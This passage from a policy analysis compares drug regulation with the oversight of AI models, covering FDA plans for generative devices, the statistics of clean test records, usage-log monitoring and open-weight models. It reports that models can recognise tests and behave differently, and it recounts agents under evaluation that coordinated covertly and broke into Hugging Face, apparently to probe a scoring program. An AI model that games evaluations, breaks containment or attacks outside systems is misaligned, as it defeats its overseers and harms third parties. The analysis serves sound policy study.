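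The agency has good reason to be reluctant to grant approval in exchange for later monitoring data, because drug companies given accelerated approval have often been slow to deliver evidence once their drug was on sale. The exchange would be safer if an authorisation expired when the data didn't arrive, much as a European conditional authorisation lapses unless the company renews it.

None of this is policy yet. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says new legislation will almost certainly be necessary. Setting policy could also take a long time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that final guidance on change plans came more than five years after the agency's first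 discussion paper on AI devices, issued in 2019.

### A general model has no indication

Reviewers use a drug's indication to decide what benefit to look for and how much risk to accept. A general-purpose AI model has no indication, and the same person may ask it for a poem and for advice about chest pain. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) warned that without a well-defined intended use, the agency may struggle to decide how risky a device is and which rules apply to it.

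Doctors can also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but they have medical training and know the patient. Chatbot users have no intermediary with comparable knowledge.

A better reply is that society already licenses doctors, whose work is also open-ended, without testing them on every case they might meet. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" approach for generative devices. According to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the agency's reason is that the possible inputs and outputs are too varied for testers to practically try a representative sample. A device would first undergo standard tests of its medical knowledge, communication and ability to stay within its role. Its maker would then check it on real cases or with actors playing patients, or in some cases run a clinical study.

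The FDA would decide how much evidence it wanted based on how independently the device acts and how much harm a mistake could do. In examples Innolitics gives from the paper, suggesting hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash is low risk, while telling someone how to adjust their insulin is high risk, although the software only gives advice in both cases. A conversation can move from low-risk to high-risk advice, so testers would have to follow long exchanges as well as single questions.

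The comparison with doctors has limits. An examiner can assume that a doctor who answers hard questions correctly can also answer easy ones, but a model may solve a difficult case and then make a mistake that no doctor would. And a bad doctor sees perhaps 30 patients a day, while a popular model could give the same bad advice to thousands.

The FDA also keeps the problem manageable by evaluating the finished device for its stated purpose, rather than the foundation model alone. Two devices it chose this year for faster development draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Sources disagree about whether the agency has authorised any generative device yet. The Congressional Research Service found none as of June 2026, but Innolitics points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December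 2025. The disagreement may arise because UpDoc uses a language model for conversation but follows a fixed medical protocol.

The AI Now Institute views drug-style approval as better suited to applications than to base models. Open-ended use makes approval before release much less effective, because a regulator can learn little about one use from good evidence about another. Regulators can still screen a base model for a few specific dangers, such as skill at hacking. Open-ended use weakens surveillance less, because surveillance covers whatever people do with the model, although analysts must still know which harms to look for.

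### What a clean test record can show

Drug trials are too small to find rare harms. AI developers can run a model thousands of times in an afternoon, but even that many tests can miss failures that would occur often in use, because people use AI far more often than they take any one drug. By the rule of three, 10,000 test runs without a failure leave a possible failure rate of up to 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At a billion uses a day, that rate would mean 300,000 failures.

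| Test runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow per day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the upper bound, and many failures would be harmless. Developers can also afford much larger tests than drug companies can. If one run costs a cent, a million runs cost $10,000, far less than a clinical trial costs. But a test in which an AI agent works for several hours costs much more, so developers will probably run the fewest tests on the systems that can do the most damage.

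Even these bounds assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Asking 100 questions 100 times each produces 10,000 runs but much less information than asking 10,000 different questions. Suppose very long conversations make up 1% of real use, the model fails in 5% of them, and the tests include none. Repeating the tests will never reveal this failure, but users will encounter it 500,000 times a day (1 billion × 1% × 5%). Attackers add to the problem by deliberately searching for failures and repeating whatever works.

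Drug trials can be just as unrepresentative, as when the Vioxx trials left out most patients with heart disease. AI developers can remedy this more easily, by testing on a sample of real conversations. The FDA's discussion paper suggests "shadow deployment" for medical devices, in which the software processes live cases but its answers do not affect anyone's care. This should work well for software that only gives advice, but it reveals less about an agent that acts on its own, because the agent's later steps depend on the effects of its earlier ones.

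### When a model recognises the test

A drug has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, but an AI model may behave differently if something in its input suggests that it is being tested.

In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers reported several kinds of evidence that AI models can recognize when they are being tested. Some models wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked like an evaluation. Others could distinguish records of tests from records of real use better than chance. In some experiments, models behaved worse when researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition. The safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra showed that newer models can be better at recognizing tests than older ones.

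If a model recognises that it is being tested, the developer can no longer assume that its good behaviour will continue outside the test. The model is not necessarily hiding anything. Some tests are so artificial that a person would notice too, and a model may treat an unlikely emergency as fiction.

Test results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave with users if the model can recognise a test. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Of 10,000 test runs without a failure, only 1,000 would provide any evidence about its behaviour with users, so the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 0.03% to 0.3%. In practice the developer would not know the 90% figure, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

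An AI model can learn to recognise tests and behave differently during them, even if nobody intended it to. Volkswagen's emissions cheating is a closer comparison than any drug, although Volkswagen cheated deliberately. More realistic tests would help, as would the secret tests that Hassabis wants. The problem mainly weakens approval before release. Surveillance of real use partly avoids it because the model is then doing real work, but a model that also recognised monitoring could behave differently under that too.

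### Harm before release

A drug in a locked laboratory cannot hurt the public, but an AI model can act on the outside world while its developer is still testing it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of a large group of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that these agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

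The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Approval before release could not have prevented the attack, because the harm occurred during the kind of test that an approval system would require.

Drug law addresses the risks of testing before approval by requiring a 30-day FDA review before a company gives a new compound to people. A similar rule for AI would make a developer describe how it will contain a dangerous evaluation, who will watch it and what will stop it. Developers run tests constantly, so a 30-day review of each one would take far too long. A regulator could instead approve standard containment rules once, as with a change plan, and review only the tests that depart from them.

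Several existing proposals reach back before release, though they would have dealt with the Hugging Face break-in to different degrees:

- The review of training runs in *Certified Safe* would give officials early warning of a model's abilities, but its security checks are mainly meant to prevent theft.
- The audits in the revised FRONTIER Act would apply when AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, so they might not cover a hacking test.
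- California's SB 53 has the largest developers send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- The outside assessors working inside OpenAI could see a risky test before it starts, but they are there by the company's invitation.

Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model, also weakens the incentive that makes drug approval work. An unapproved drug earns its maker almost nothing, but a developer refused permission to release an AI model would lose sales and could still use the model to write software and speed up research. Approval at release therefore comes too late to address the risks of internal use, and ordinary surveillance does not cover them because there are no outside users to report problems.

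### Harms that many people share

Most drug side effects affect patients separately. If a million people take a drug with a 1-in-10,000 risk of liver failure, about 100 will develop it over months or years. The first few cases can alert the regulator in time to protect many of the rest.

Now suppose a million businesses use software written by the same model, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the model has put the same exploitable flaw in all of it. The average harm is again 100 cases. But 9,999 times out of 10,000 nothing happens, and the other time an attacker could hit all million businesses at once. Regulators monitoring for harm would see no early cases, because the first sign of trouble might be that attack.

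Medicine has had shared failures too. Every bottle of Massengill's elixir contained the same poison, and a contaminated batch can still harm many patients at once. But a batch is limited in size, and one patient's liver failure doesn't spread to other people. The developer of a hosted model can also correct a fault for every user at once, though this helps much more with a fault that does its damage gradually than with a cyberattack that takes an hour.

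Staged release limits the harm from a shared fault when that harm grows with the number of users, but it gives little protection if a single malicious user could do enormous damage. Shared harms weaken surveillance more than they weaken pre-release approval. They are a reason to require stronger evidence before release, even though a rare shared flaw is hard to find in tests.

### Models that nobody can recall

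In 1937 FDA inspectors recovered almost all of Massengill's elixir. A regulator could not do the same with an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded the parameters can make perfect copies, run them privately and retrain them to remove the safeguards. Deleting the file from a website will slow its spread, but the existing copies will still work.

The developer also has no record of how people use these copies, so surveillance loses both its main source of data and its strongest remedy. Gene therapy is similar in one way, since doctors could not remove Elevidys from a patient after infusing it. But the FDA could stop further infusions, whereas a regulator that found a serious danger in an open-weight model could not stop new people from using it.

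People who favour open release have some good replies. Independent researchers can examine the model itself instead of relying on the developer's account. A hospital that runs its own copy avoids the unannounced updates that worry the FDA, because the copy changes only if the hospital changes it. If equally capable models are already available, withholding one more achieves little.

These replies are strongest for models with modest abilities. If a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, publishing its parameters leaves no chance to correct a mistake, so approval before release matters much more. A developer could first offer the model as a hosted service, gather evidence from its use, and publish the parameters only if no serious danger appeared. Even then, one country's approval process could not keep out a file published in another.

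### What usage logs make possible

Hosted AI models provide better data on use than drug regulators get from spontaneous reports of side effects. Those reports do not show how many people took a drug, but an AI developer can count every use of its hosted model.

| Source | Number of people or uses | What happened to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous reports on drugs | Unknown | Known for the cases that someone reports |
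| Health records | Known within the database | Known if the patient sought care |
| Usage logs for a hosted model | Known | Usually unknown after the conversation ends |

The amount of data is also enormous. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, analysts need a random sample of about 30,000. A model used a billion times a day produces that many in less than three seconds.

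Judging the conversations is harder than collecting them, so developers use other AI systems to search for problems. Suppose a monitoring system catches every real failure but wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a failure, a billion conversations a day would produce 100,000 true alarms and about 10 million false ones. About one alarm in a hundred would be real. In practice, people would have to check a sample of the flagged conversations, and a sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the system had missed. The FDA's discussion paper proposes a similar check for medical devices, in which clinicians would periodically review a sample of real cases.

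Developers can also investigate a problem by running the same conversation a thousand times on the old model and a thousand times on the new one, whereas a doctor cannot return a patient to the day before treatment and try again without the drug. Developers can assign different versions to users at random and, if the new one is worse, restore the old one within hours. These advantages greatly strengthen surveillance, and they are the best argument for releasing some models on less evidence than a drug would need.

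But the developer holds the logs, not the regulator, and it may have promised some customers not to keep their conversations. It may also prefer not to look for problems that would force it to withdraw a profitable model. A system like Sentinel would partly solve this. Developers would keep their logs and run the regulator's queries on them, which would protect users' privacy while letting officials ask their own questions. The regulator would still need the power to audit the answers.

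Monitoring also has to happen where people use the product. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) called for repeated local checks of how AI performs after release. A device that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients or equipment, and an average across all users could hide the difference.

### Tracing a harm to its cause

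Even complete logs may not show whether a model caused a harm, partly because, as the AI Now Institute pointed out, it is hard to trace a fault to one component. If a hospital chatbot recommends the wrong dose, the cause may be a recent change to the foundation model, unclear instructions written by the chatbot's maker, an out-of-date drug database, or a nurse's error in typing the patient's weight. Investigators could change one component at a time and run the case again, but only if every company had kept the exact version it was using. They might also need many runs, because a generative model can give different answers to the same question.

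Harms that develop over time in a person's life are even harder to trace to a model. If someone becomes severely depressed after months of conversations with a chatbot, investigators can read the conversations in the log, but they can't tell from it what would have happened without the chatbot. People who turn to a chatbot in distress are already more likely to become ill than those who don't. Researchers had the same difficulty with the arthritis drug Vioxx, because older people with arthritis also have heart attacks without taking it.

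Randomly assigning people to two versions of a model can show whether one is worse than the other, but not whether both are harmful. The Exondys 51 trial had the same limitation, because it could compare three doses but had no placebo group. To learn whether both versions are harmful, researchers would also need a group of people who did not use the chatbot at all, and they would have to follow users and non-users for months.

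Misuse raises the separate question of whether the attacker could have succeeded with another tool. Anthropic argued that this was true of the Fable 5 jailbreak. Investigators can check such a claim by giving other models the same task, but only if they know which model the attacker used. OpenAI did not find that its own agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face break-in until a week after the attack ended.
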